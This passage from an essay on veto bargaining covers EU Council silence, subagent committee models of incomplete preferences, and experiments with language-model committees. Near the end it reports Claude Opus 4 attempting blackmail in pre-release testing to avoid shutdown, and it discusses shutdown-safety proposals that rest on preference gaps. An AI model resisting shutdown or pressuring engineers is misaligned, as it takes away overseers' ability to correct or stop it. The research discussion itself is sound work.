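Earlier bargaining removes many objections. According to Le Taurillon's *The Council of the EU*, working groups of national officials took just over two fifths of the Council's decisions in 2003, committees another fifth, and ministers about a third. When an item reaches the ministers, the one in the chair typically says there seems to be a consensus or a qualified majority. If nobody objects, the Council can adopt the item without a roll call.

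The ministers' silence is much like that in Urfalino's committees, but it has a different cause. Novak argues that ministers can usually tell when they are about to lose, and keep quiet to avoid blame at home. In *The Silence of Ministers*, Novak (2013) explains that they expect voters to accuse them of failing to defend the national interest, and that a recorded "no" would prove they had fought and lost. Writing in La Vie des idées, she says that the real goal is to mask defeated minorities rather than to avoid them.

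A silent minister might also be trying to stay on good terms with colleagues whose votes she will need later, so avoiding blame is probably not her only reason. Either way, her voters cannot tell whether she supported the law, tried and failed to change it, or never tried, so they have little basis for judging her.

### Does early bargaining lower costs or move them?

Agranov and Tergiman's experiment is the best evidence that talking first can make unanimity cheaper. But they counted only the money that groups lost, not the time they spent talking. Talking saved a group about 14% of a $5 pot, or 70 cents. Conversations about the game lasted 58 seconds on average. At $20 an hour, roughly what these students were earning, that much of five people's time would cost about $1.60, which is more than talking saved.

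That comparison is rough, because repeated votes in the silent groups took time too. With a pot of $500, the gain from a minute of talk would be many times the value of the time spent. Still, a group that records only the length of its formal meetings will overestimate how much time it saves by talking beforehand.

*Legislative bargaining with costly communication* reports an experiment in which every second of conversation raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, leaving the players with less in total than they could have shared. Groups talked for longer under unanimity than under majority rule, so part of the loss from requiring everyone's agreement came from the conversation before any proposal.

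Informal talks before a meeting are harder for members with small staffs. A government with two trade diplomats cannot follow six informal meetings in one afternoon, while one with thirty can send somebody to each. By the time a text reaches the full membership, the smaller government must accept it or hold up everyone else. An objection at that stage looks obstructive and may concern a point that the others settled weeks ago.

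Pressure may also make a member government accept a bad deal. The talks may then be short, but the government suffers a loss that its veto was supposed to prevent. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the group has lower decision costs but higher external costs. If we counted only delay, this would look like an improvement.

Bargaining beforehand therefore seems to reduce the burden on groups like the students in California, who had equal power and mostly talked in front of everyone. Steinberg's findings suggest that in the GATT, much of the burden moved to weaker members. In the EU Council, a minister who keeps quiet would often have lost an open vote anyway, so her silence mainly hides that loss.

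### How to tell agreement from pressure

Steinberg's description of law-based bargaining suggests that if agreement is real, every member should prefer the decision to what it had before, and the gains should not go mostly to the strongest. Researchers should compare the decision with what members had when the talks began. By the end of the Uruguay Round, countries that signed may well have preferred the package to being left outside, but only because the old agreement was disappearing.

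Comparing drafts can show who gave way. If the final version includes changes that each member wanted, and members conceded mainly on points that mattered less to them, they probably traded. If small or dependent members made most of the concessions, including on points they had called vital, pressure is more likely. A sharper test is whether a country objects more often once it no longer needs a large member's aid or market. It should if pressure had kept it quiet, but if it had really agreed, it should object about as often as before.

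If Novak is right that EU ministers stay quiet about defeats to avoid blame, defeated ministers should object less often on subjects that voters follow than on obscure ones. Researchers could test this by comparing governments' opening positions with the final laws. A minister who recorded no objection to a law far from her opening position may have been beaten, but she may also have been persuaded or compensated elsewhere.

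An experiment could separate fairness from pressure more cleanly by letting Agranov and Tergiman's groups keep their chat but allowing one member to take 20 tokens from anyone who rejected her proposals. The divisions should stay equal if talking protects the weak by reminding everybody what is fair, but the strong member's share should rise if talking lets her make threats. Nearly every proposal might pass at once in both cases, so the rate of delay would not distinguish them.

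## Would a committee of subagents with vetoes stay a committee?

The three villages considering a road and a library could have both only if A stopped blocking the library and B stopped blocking the road. Some theorists think the parts of a single agent would make the same kind of deal, leaving the agent with no internal vetoes.

The debate is about a model that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*. It treats an agent as a committee of subagents. The committee is always in some state, such as owning a particular pizza, and sometimes gets an offer to change to another. Each member ranks all the states. The committee accepts an offer only if no member objects, and otherwise stays in its current state.

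### Consistent, but with no utility function

Theorists usually describe a rational agent with a utility function, which gives every option a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. The money pump is a common argument for this. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, somebody can charge you a small fee for each swap until you are back where you started, with less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) explains that these arguments try to show that an agent who breaks some rule of rationality would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

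The committee accepts a change only if no member is worse off by her own ranking, so a series of changes can't bring it back to the same pizza with less money, as long as at least one member cares about the money.

Yet the committee may have no utility function. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) show this in *Why Not Subagents?*, where the two of them form a committee to choose a pizza. The numbers are their utilities.

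| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both like sausage most and cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But their committee can't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni. For example, John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the switch back.

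No utility function fits these preferences. Giving unranked options the same number would make mushroom equal to anchovy and anchovy equal to pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, but both members prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness, in which the agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Where the pattern doesn't occur, unranked options can share a number and a utility function works.

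An agent with a gap in its ranking also behaves differently from an indifferent one. Somebody indifferent between mushroom and anchovy would trade mushroom for anchovy plus a penny. The committee wouldn't, because John would still much rather have mushroom and would veto the trade.

Every such committee has a ranking without cycles, possibly with gaps. Conversely, any ranking of this kind can be represented by a committee with one member for each complete ranking that agrees with it. If the original ranking puts B above A, every member does too. If it leaves A and B unranked relative to each other, some members prefer A and others prefer B, so somebody objects to a swap in either direction.

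Three complete rankings agree with the pizza committee's incomplete one, with anchovy above pepperoni, between pepperoni and mushroom, or below mushroom. David holds the first and John the last. The committee doesn't need a third member with the middle ranking, because she would accept anything that both of them accept. The order dimension of a ranking is the smallest number of members needed to represent it, and it can be infinite if there are infinitely many options.

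### Gambles

Wentworth's first essay covered only choices with certain outcomes. Nau (2006) had already published a similar result for choices under uncertainty in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. He took a standard list of axioms for rational choice and dropped the one that requires a complete ranking. The resulting preferences are those of a group of expected-utility maximisers who must all agree, but who can differ in their beliefs as well as their tastes.

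Such a group can make odd choices. Suppose there is also an onion pizza, worth 1.5 to David and 1.25 to John. The committee can't rank it against mushroom or anchovy. But a coin toss between mushroom and anchovy is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John on average, so both prefer the toss to onion, even though the committee doesn't prefer either possible result to onion. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent whose preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of options can't both avoid choices like this one and obey the independence axiom. That axiom requires an agent that prefers A to B also to prefer a gamble that might give it A to the same gamble with B in its place. The paper proposes keeping the gaps and giving up independence.

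### A contract not to object

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, later persuaded Wentworth that such a committee would not last. Two members, David and John, both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if the committee has mushroom and can get pepperoni only by going through anchovy, their vetoes keep it with mushroom.

John and David can sign a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to block a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to block a change from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee then ranks the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Neither of them holds this middle ranking.

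Whether the contract is fair depends on how often each offer comes. If the committee usually has anchovy when it is offered pepperoni, David gives way far more often than John. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the promises depend on chance.

Suppose the committee has a 1/4 chance of holding mushroom and a 3/4 chance of holding anchovy. It then gets one offer, which is anchovy if it has mushroom and pepperoni if it has anchovy. Without a contract, either John or David blocks the offer. Under the contract, John always gives way and David gives way with probability 1/3. The committee therefore gains anchovy in 1/4 of cases and gives it up in 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 of cases.

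| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending with mushroom | 1/4 | 0 |
| Chance of ending with anchovy | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Chance of ending with pepperoni | 0 | 1/4 |
| David's expected utility | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| John's expected utility | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The chance of anchovy stays the same, and the entire chance of mushroom moves to pepperoni. Both members gain 0.25. They would both gain no matter what numbers they attached to anchovy, so they can agree to this contract if they know each other's rankings, without knowing how strongly the other feels.

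Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available wherever a ranking is strongly incomplete, and that the members will keep signing such contracts until none would help. No strong incompleteness is then left, so the committee has a utility function like an ordinary agent.

Wentworth returned to the question because Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, had proposed using gaps in an AI system's preferences to make it safe to switch off. The system would have no preference between being shut down and carrying on, so it wouldn't use any resources to influence which happened. If such gaps tend to close, the proposal may not work. By the same argument, someone might make money by arranging contracts for deadlocked groups in return for a share of the gains. One reader imagined an entrepreneur approaching San Francisco Bay Area residents who kept blocking one another's building projects,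 and offering contracts under which each would, with a carefully chosen probability, not object.

Filling the gaps would not necessarily produce an expected-utility maximiser. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) discusses a cautious way to complete a unanimity rule, in which a group that can't agree judges each option by its least favourable assessment. Mushroom and anchovy then score 1 each, the value to the less satisfied member. A coin toss between them gives David 2 and John 1.5 on average, so it scores 1.5. The committee can now rank everything, but it prefers a toss between two equally good pizzas to either of them, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. It may also regret its plan once the coin lands, because the chosen pizza scores only 1.

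### What could stop them signing

The example assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely. Suppose instead that John thinks the chance of holding mushroom is 3/5 and David thinks it is 1/5. John expects to give way often, so he will sign only if David gives way with probability at least 3/4. David expects anchovy most of the time and will give way with probability at most 1/2, so no contract of this kind suits them both. If their beliefs were swapped, each would expect the other to do most of the yielding, and they would agree easily.

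Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who disagree about the odds could add a bet to the contract. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had already worked out what the best such arrangement must look like when two people build a machine to act for both of them. The machine should judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs and give more weight over time to whoever's beliefs predict events better. If the committee turns out to hold mushroom, which John thought three times as likely as David did, the weight on John's wishes relative to David's should triple. The result is a single agent, but its priorities shift as it learns, so no fixed weighting of the two utility functions describes it.

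*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) points out that such a contract in effect settles bets between the people who signed it, and that it works only if they uphold it afterwards. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds another limit, in a model where individuals may have gaps in their preferences. In one of its two cases, a group can give weight only to the tastes of members who share a single set of probabilities.

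Even with shared beliefs, the two members have to settle on terms. If John always gives way, both gain as long as David gives way with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. John would prefer 2/3 and David 1/6. If John doesn't know David's utilities, David can exaggerate how much he minds giving up anchovy for pepperoni, as B's mayor could exaggerate the harm from the road. David values pepperoni at 2, but if John believed he valued it at only 1.25, David would seem unable to accept a probability above about 0.38. As long as John knows David's ranking, no exaggeration can push this limit below 1/3, so a deal is always possible, but the two may still fail to agree on one. A comment on *Why Not Subagents?* cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which two people with private information about what a deal is worth to them can't always be relied on to make it, even when both would benefit.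 The two can avoid some of this difficulty by settling for the contract that leaves anchovy unchanged, since that needs no claims about strength of feeling, but neither has to accept it.

Another reader raised the problem of irreversible choices, using the example of two castaways waiting for a rescue boat with one free seat. Neither will agree to the other being saved, and the reader expected bargaining to fail and one to kill the other. The castaways might instead agree to toss a coin, since an even chance of rescue is better than a fight. But the loser of the toss is about to die and has no reason to keep his word.

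The pizza contract has a milder version of the same weakness. In 1/4 of cases, John has to accept anchovy instead of mushroom, so he loses 1 and David gains 2. In another 1/4, David has to accept pepperoni instead of anchovy, so he loses 1 and John gains 2. In the remaining half, nothing changes. Whoever has to give way would be better off breaking the contract at that point. David could also falsely claim that the random draw had excused him, unless John can see how the number was drawn. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members can commit to the contract. That is easier for people with courts, or for a programmer writing a machine's preferences, than for subagents with no one to enforce their agreements.

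### Can one agent do without the contract?

The committee's members consider future offers when they negotiate an agreement, but not when they trade. John bargains beforehand over all the offers to come, then blocks anchovy without asking what the next offer might be. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent, but say it makes sense if something else sets the preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution or the process that trains an AI system.

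Thornley replied that an agent which looks ahead doesn't need a contract. Under his Caprice Rule, the agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses freely among the rest. Suppose the committee has mushroom and knows it can trade it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. The rule excludes keeping mushroom because both functions rate pepperoni higher. It allows both stopping at anchovy and going on to pepperoni, so the committee avoids the loss without ranking those two.

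This wouldn't be enough for two real people. Once John has allowed anchovy, David has no reason to accept pepperoni, and John is left with the topping he likes least of the three. John would need David to promise beforehand that he will accept pepperoni. A single agent with a gap in its preferences has no members who could be cheated like this, so whether foresight can replace the contract depends on whether the members really exist.

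Wentworth answered that an agent may think about the future without knowing which offers will come. Thornley then extended his rule to uncertain offers. Suppose a pepperoni offer will follow the anchovy one with probability q, and the agent would accept it. By John's utilities, taking anchovy is worth 1 + 2q and keeping mushroom is worth 2. If q is less than 1/2, the two choices are unranked, so an agent that keeps mushroom hasn't acted against its own preferences.

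He also gave an example in which a designer seems to gain nothing by closing a gap in advance. A short-sighted agent that can't rank A and B has to choose one. In half of cases, choosing B would let it later swap B for A+, a better version of A. In the other half, choosing A would let it later swap A for B+. If the agent picks A in the first case or B in the second, it misses a better version of what it has. This happens with probability 1/2 however the agent chooses, so fixing the choice between A and B doesn't help.

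The designer could fix the later swaps instead. An agent that always keeps what it has when it can't rank the alternative will end up with A or B. If the designer makes it accept a swap whenever one is offered, it will have A+ or B+ half the time. It would then treat A and B as equally good, and A+ and B+ as equally good but better than A and B, which a utility function can represent. Thornley's example therefore seems to favour Wentworth and Lorell, at least when the agent is short-sighted and the designer isn't.

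In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley objects more broadly that a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because its conclusion depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses. He thinks a crucial assumption in the argument for complete preferences is probably false.

The fullest formal reply is Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which an agent can pick any plan that is acceptable to it now and wasn't already strictly worse than another such plan. He proves that an agent following this rule never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen, and that it can do this without completing its preferences. He thinks Wentworth and Lorell reached the opposite result because their agent looks only one step ahead and leaves its current state only for something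 it strictly prefers.

An agent might avoid losses and still gradually lose the gaps in its preferences, as one choice after another commits it. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He argues, conceptually rather than by proof, that it doesn't arise when the agent can foresee the choices it might face. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, its destination is predictable, but it has not come to prefer water. Some gaps can close when an agent discovers options it had never considered. Petersen proves a limit on this for cases without chance events. If the options fall into groups that can be ranked internally but not against each other, the agent will always still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

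Wentworth was not persuaded, and argued in the discussion below Petersen's article that an agent which picks a plan at the start and then follows it behaves from then on as if it had complete preferences. Such an agent might work to get the button pressed if its plan involves being switched off, or to prevent this if its plan involves staying on. Petersen replied that an agent offered the same options again could choose differently, unlike an agent with a strict ranking, and that Thornley's proposal has further conditions to stop the agent interfering with the button. They never agreed on whether such an agent would pay to move from one side of a gap to the other, which Wentworth saw as the question that mattered.

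Petersen also said that his results don't depend on subagents. A committee can describe any incomplete ranking, but the ranking may have gaps because the agent lacks information or hasn't thought about the choice for long enough. The agent would then have no members who could sign anything. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and is offered an anchovy pizza plus a dollar, then later a mushroom pizza plus a dollar in exchange for the anchovy. If it chooses arbitrarily between unranked options, it might take both offers and end up with a mushroom pizza and two dollars. David and John would turn down the first offer if they didn't care enough about a dollar.

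Wentworth answered that if the imagined members would gain by trading vetoes, the agent they describe should gain by committing itself to the same choices, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen thought that deals among members would be the main obstacle to building an agent with lasting gaps out of actual subagents.

### Signing away a veto and seldom using it

John and David could also leave their vetoes in place and hold back from using them. Suppose they face the pizza choice afresh every round, follow the terms of the contract without having signed it, and go back to blocking each other for good if either of them breaks the terms. A member whose turn it is to give way loses 1 now and protects an expected gain of 0.25 in every later round. If w is the weight that each round gets compared with the one before, he gives way as long as

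0.25 × w / (1 − w) ≥ 1,

which means that w must be at least 0.8. This is the restraint that the model of the Antarctic meetings describes, and it relies on the same threat, which nobody may want to carry out.

With w = 0.9, the future gains are worth 2.25 to each of them. They give way when they would lose 1 by doing so, so their pizza choices are the same as under the contract. But John would block an offer that made him lose 5. If he had signed away all his vetoes, he would have to accept that loss, and no contract can list every exception in advance.

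A Quaker who stands aside likewise gives up one objection but can still object next time. If a meeting adopted majority voting, its members would agree in advance not to stop a decision when they were outnumbered, which is close to what Wentworth and Lorell recommend. Friends may have declined to do this because restraint already gives them most of the gains on ordinary business, and they value the right to be taken seriously on a grave matter more than the remaining gains.

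The contract does have one advantage for members who often give way. Its probabilities ensure that everyone gains on average if the forecasts behind them are right. Nobody in a Quaker meeting keeps such accounts, so a quiet member can stand aside for a weighty Friend for years and get nothing in return. But if the forecasts are wrong, the signer is worse off than the Friend. When most offers turn out to be pepperoni for anchovy, David has to keep giving way at the agreed rate, while a Friend in his position can stop.

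## Could the conditions for lasting consensus hold inside one agent?

A Quaker who tires of standing aside can leave or join another yearly meeting, but the parts of a single agent can't. If a woman wants both to sleep and to finish her work, both desires are bound by whatever she does tonight, and the same is true of conflicting tendencies inside a neural network. Subagents therefore can't become like-minded by splitting into separate groups, as Quakers did. They would have to be compatible from the start or have some reason to tolerate each other.

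### Can every part gain from joining?

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when several agents would all be better off as one. They have in mind language models, which generate text by giving every possible next piece of text a probability. They treat any set of probabilities over outcomes as an agent. An agent tends to bring about the outcomes it gives high probability, so the same probabilities represent both its beliefs and its goals. Agent i values an outcome o at ln Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. This log score is zero for an outcome the agent was sure of and very negative for one it thought nearly impossible.

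To combine two agents, Lee and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ / Z

The weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, and Z is the number that makes the combined probabilities add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric average. It suits neural networks because they add up scores before turning them into probabilities, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. An agent gains from joining if its expected log score is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

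Suppose one part of a person gives staying in tonight a probability of 0.8, and another part gives it 0.6. The only alternative is going out. Their odds on staying in are 4 and 1.5. With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of 4 × 1.5, or about 2.45, which is a probability of 0.71. With two outcomes, the gain of a part that started at xᵢ simplifies to

(0.71 − xᵢ) × ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

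The first part therefore loses about 0.12 and the second gains about 0.04. Both lean towards staying in, so under the log score each does better as staying in becomes more probable. But the combined probability always falls between their two probabilities, so the part with the stronger leaning loses. If the parts lean in opposite directions, say at 0.8 and 0.3, both lose. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, no weights can make one of two differing parts better off without making the other worse off.

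With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. The next example follows a recipe from the paper.

| Outcome | First part | Second part | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Cinema | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Bar | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

Each part gains about 0.13. The first almost rules out the bar and the second almost rules out the cinema, so multiplying their probabilities shrinks both second choices, and the probability they lose goes to staying in. The combined agent is surer of staying in than either part was. With only two outcomes, the parts would have no separate second choices to cancel.

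An ordinary average of the probabilities would give the cinema and the bar about 0.05 each, and both parts would lose about 0.23. Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can never make every part better off. They compare it to picking one part at random and letting it dictate.

In this theory, parts fit together when they share a first choice and rule out each other's second choices. Being nearly identical isn't enough, because splitting an agent into near copies can't make every copy strictly better off. Some collections of agents don't fit together under any weights.

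The measure of benefit is odd, though. The first part could gain 0.23 without a partner by always staying in. Much of its gain from joining comes from being more decisive, which doesn't explain why it would need the other part. The log score also treats whatever a part expects as good for it, so rain counts as a success for a part that is 90% sure of rain, even if that part would prefer sun. Lee and colleagues first define an agent's welfare separately from its beliefs, but their main results merge the two.

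They also show that an agent can gain from joining a larger one while one of its own parts loses. A trade union can likewise gain from a deal that leaves some members worse off. So whether every part gains depends on how finely one divides the whole into parts.

### Restraint between today's self and tomorrow's

Subagents may also exist one after another. As Ainslie (2013) argues in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, a person's self-control is a bargain among her present and future selves. She needs one because people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. A reward worth V now has a present value of

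V / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. Suppose a drink tonight is worth 55 to a woman, a clear head tomorrow is worth 100, and k is 1 per day. Tonight she compares 55 with 100/2 = 50, so she drinks. Yesterday she compared 55/2 = 27.5 with 100/3 = 33.3, so she planned not to.

Now suppose she believes that whatever she does tonight she will do every evening this week. Seven drinks are worth about 143 to her and seven clear mornings about 172, so she stays sober. Ainslie describes this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which later selves are less likely to cooperate if today's self defects. Any excuse for treating tonight as an exception could then undermine her self-control. If she decides that her birthday doesn't count, she is back to comparing 55 with 50.

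The committee models rely on a threat to keep members from blocking, but nobody may want to carry it out. This account doesn't need a threat, because after a lapse the woman has less reason to expect that she will be sober next week, so staying sober tomorrow seems less worth the effort.

The same mechanism makes the bargain fragile. Ainslie describes a recovering alcoholic who notices that she is putting off an unrelated task, takes it as a sign of a weak will, and becomes less confident that she will stay sober. He compares an addict who has broken every resolution she can think of to a bankrupt whom nobody will lend to. The advice to stay sober one day at a time makes sense as a way to start again with very little trust in oneself.

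Ainslie's selves have no vetoes, however. Each self has sole control while it lasts, so tomorrow's self can't stop tonight's drink. Restraint here means not taking advantage of that control, and at best his account supports cooperation among parts that take turns being in charge.

Ainslie says that such processes are hard to test. He reports an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing they had drunk alcohol made them crave more, but the alcohol itself did not. In other experiments, people chose larger, later rewards more often when researchers told them that their present choice might predict their later ones, though the effect was weaker than when the first choice bound them for the whole series. Both results fit his account, but the second doesn't require any bargaining, because anyone who adds up a whole series of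 rewards will be more patient than someone who looks at one. A single agent that predicts its own behaviour might do everything that Ainslie's selves do.

Other researchers doubt that people weigh rewards at all when they act on a bad habit. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, describe an influential view that a strong habit is an automatic response to a cue, and that craving may be an explanation people make up afterwards. If so, there is no reward-seeking interest to bargain with. Wang and Monterosso think automatic responses explain only part of the behaviour. A driver who notices she is heading for her old office turns round, while a smoker who notices she is on her way to buy cigarettes keeps going. Small daily payments for not smoking also help people quit, which wouldn't happen if rewards had no influence.

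Wang and Monterosso think that habit influences which option comes to mind first, and that people often evaluate only that option. A habit would then have something like the power of the junior official who writes the first draft in ringi. They also cite evidence that people who report the fewest problems with self-control act largely from habit in matters such as health and money. These people may have little internal conflict because the question of what to do seldom comes up, much as the Swiss Federal Council seldom discusses the items on its orange list.

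### What sharing a body changes

Parts of an agent that share a body are all worse off when they can't decide. A person who dithers between eating and drinking gets hungrier and thirstier, so the delay also harms a part that blocks one option. This gives the parts a common reason to settle. A wish to rest is an exception, because it is satisfied whenever the other parts are deadlocked.

Most of an agent's choices matter little to any one part, and it probably makes them without conflict. A few matter a great deal. Suppose a drug would permanently end a craving. If the craving is a subagent, it would have no future decisions in which to benefit from compromising now, so it would have no reason not to block the drug. A part that faces its own end and can't leave should resist harder than any human member of the three institutions.

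Bargaining beforehand could be much easier inside one agent. In the experiments where strangers divided money, everyone knew what the others wanted, and groups that could talk rarely delayed agreement. Subagents that draw on the same memory might also know each other's preferences, which would make it hard to exaggerate an objection. But they may have no way to make each other offers. An agent that acts every second also has no time for nemawashi over each action, so its subagents would have to agree on general policies. And a subagent that controls what the agent notices or remembers could get its way by keeping a question from arising.

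Copying a network doesn't separate its parts, since each copy contains all of them. Somebody could train the copies differently until each kept only some of the original tendencies. This would resemble a Quaker separation, except that an outsider would have decided on it.

### Could training remove a part that blocks?

Philadelphia Friends reached unity on slavery partly by disowning the members who held out. Developers can try something similar with a neural network, since training should weaken any part whose objections lower the network's reward. But training would not correct a part that stood aside throughout, and that part might start to block decisions later, when the stakes were higher. The learning programs that took turns making proposals had a similar problem, because punishment came up too rarely for training to correct their rules for it.

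Lee and colleagues mention a possible example of a leftover part. In pre-release testing, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a preference for self-preservation that training had neither rewarded nor removed, but it could also be a tendency of the whole model that appears only under unusual conditions.

Strengthening a good part can even strengthen a bad one. The "Waluigi effect", named after the hostile counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games, is the observation that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to get the opposite behaviour out of it. Lee and colleagues model it with the combined probabilities. For small changes in the weights, the change in the logarithm of an outcome's probability is roughly

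Δβ₁ × v₁(o) + Δβ₂ × v₂(o) + …,

where vᵢ(o) measures how much more part i favours the outcome than it favours outcomes on average. Suppose training raises the weight of the helpful persona by 0.10, while the network's overall behaviour has to stay the same. If a hostile persona pulls in exactly the opposite direction and twice as hard, its weight must rise by 0.05 to cancel the change. The other 0.15 then has to come from parts that are neutral between the two.

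The result holds only if training hardly changes behaviour. Developers often limit how much training changes a model, to preserve its abilities, but they train it to change some of its behaviour. Once they allow enough change, the hostile persona's weight no longer has to rise. The proof also assumes that training doesn't take weight from other parts that side with the helpful persona.

Lee and colleagues also argue that developers should deliberately bring out the hostile persona and then suppress it. They prove that this lowers the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing the helpful persona alone, when both methods may change the model by the same small amount. They did not test this on a trained model.

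A developer would also have to know which part to remove. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent's probabilities can arise from any number of different parts, as long as at least two have some weight. A network's behaviour alone therefore can't show whether it contains parts that block, or how many.

### Objections that weigh without stopping everything

A part of an agent could have some protection without having a full veto. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) describes a family of methods that maximise a geometric average instead of the ordinary average used in the standard theory of choice. Applied to subagents, the method measures each part's gain over some fallback and chooses the option with the highest geometric average of the gains. With two equally weighted parts, this average is the square root of the product of their gains.

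| Option | First part's gain | Second part's gain | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 400 | 0.1 | 200 | 6.3 |
| D | 400 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

B beats A, despite A's higher total, because A does little for the second part. C beats B because the first part's very large gain makes up for the second part getting almost nothing. D comes last because a zero gain for either part makes the product zero. Similarly, in the geometric pool of Lee and colleagues, an outcome gets zero probability overall if any one part gives it zero. They call this a veto effect, though their theorems assume that no probability is exactly zero.

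A part's protection depends on its fallback. The essay *unpacking geometric rationality* assumes fallbacks of zero, but the right fallback isn't always obvious. If the second part's fallback were one unit lower, all its gains would be one unit higher. D would then have a geometric average of 20 and beat B by a wide margin. A part therefore has close to a veto over any option that leaves it no better off than its fallback, and less influence over options that leave it better off. Among people, the fallback is usually what they would have without an agreement. Parts that have never existed separately have no obvious equivalent.

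Garrabrant applies the method to a person who wants to save the world and to play video games, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If the value of each activity rises in proportion to the time spent on it, maximising an ordinary average would give all of her time to one activity. Maximising the geometric average gives two thirds of her time to saving the world and one third to video games.

He then supposes that her work could count for one, two, three, four or five times as much, depending on which world she is in. If a single wish to play covers all five worlds, she should only play in the two where her work counts least and only work in the other three. But if she has five separate wishes to play, one for each world, and they share the weight of 1/3, she should spend 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of her time working in the five worlds, respectively. Her wants are much the same in both cases, so her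 choice depends on how one counts the parts.

An agent using this method can prefer a gamble to any of its possible results, like the pizza committee that judged each option by its least satisfied member. If one option gives everything to the first part and another gives everything to the second, each scores zero, but a coin toss between them scores more. Garrabrant accepts this and therefore rejects the independence axiom. In his example, a married couple is choosing where to live. The husband prefers Boston and the wife prefers Atlanta, but he may get a job in California, which he would like best. The numbers here are made up to fit his story.

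| City | Husband | Wife |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 9 | 2 |
| California | 30 | 2 |

If California were impossible, they would choose Boston, where the product is 18, over Atlanta, where it is 3. Suppose he has an 80% chance of getting the job. If Boston is their fallback, his expected value is 25.8 and hers is 2, for a product of 51.6. If Atlanta is their fallback, the figures are 24.2 and 2.2, for a product of about 53.2. So they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because he does so well if he gets the job.

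If he doesn't get the job, he has to move to Atlanta to make up for a stroke of luck he didn't have, and he would be happier reopening the question. Garrabrant's couple keep their plan because they value its fairness. Two subagents that didn't value its fairness would need another reason to keep it, such as restraint or a contract that removes the veto. An ordinary utility function could also reproduce the couple's choice if it treated "Atlanta after not getting the job" as a different outcome from "Atlanta".

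The essay *Geometric UDT* extends the product rule to parts that disagree about facts. It treats an agent's hypotheses about the world as the parties and picks the policy with the largest product of gains. Gains are measured from a fallback, which is the result under each hypothesis if the agent simply updated on its evidence and acted.

### Three language models and one ballot

Experimenters can't yet hold a vote among the parts of a network, but they can have several copies of a language model vote as a committee. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), Ali had one model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them, the proposer, chose a plan, and all three voted on it. If the vote failed, every group got a fallback payoff.

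The first study used GPT-4.1. In twelve of its games the groups' interests conflicted, and each game offered exactly one compromise that would benefit all three groups. Ali ran each of these games twice under each voting rule, once with the representatives' messages visible and once without. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, each at some group's expense. Under unanimity, two passed, and both benefited all three groups. In six other games, where the groups' interests coincided, the best plan always passed under both rules.

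Unanimity prevented losses but usually left the groups with the status quo, which is roughly the trade-off Buchanan and Tullock described. But holdouts weren't why the status quo usually remained, since proposers put the compromise to a vote in only two of the 24 cases under unanimity, and the other representatives never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers.

For the later games, Ali used Qwen3-Next-80B and a simpler menu of four plans. Before each offer, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly ask for a different one. One game looked like this.

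| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

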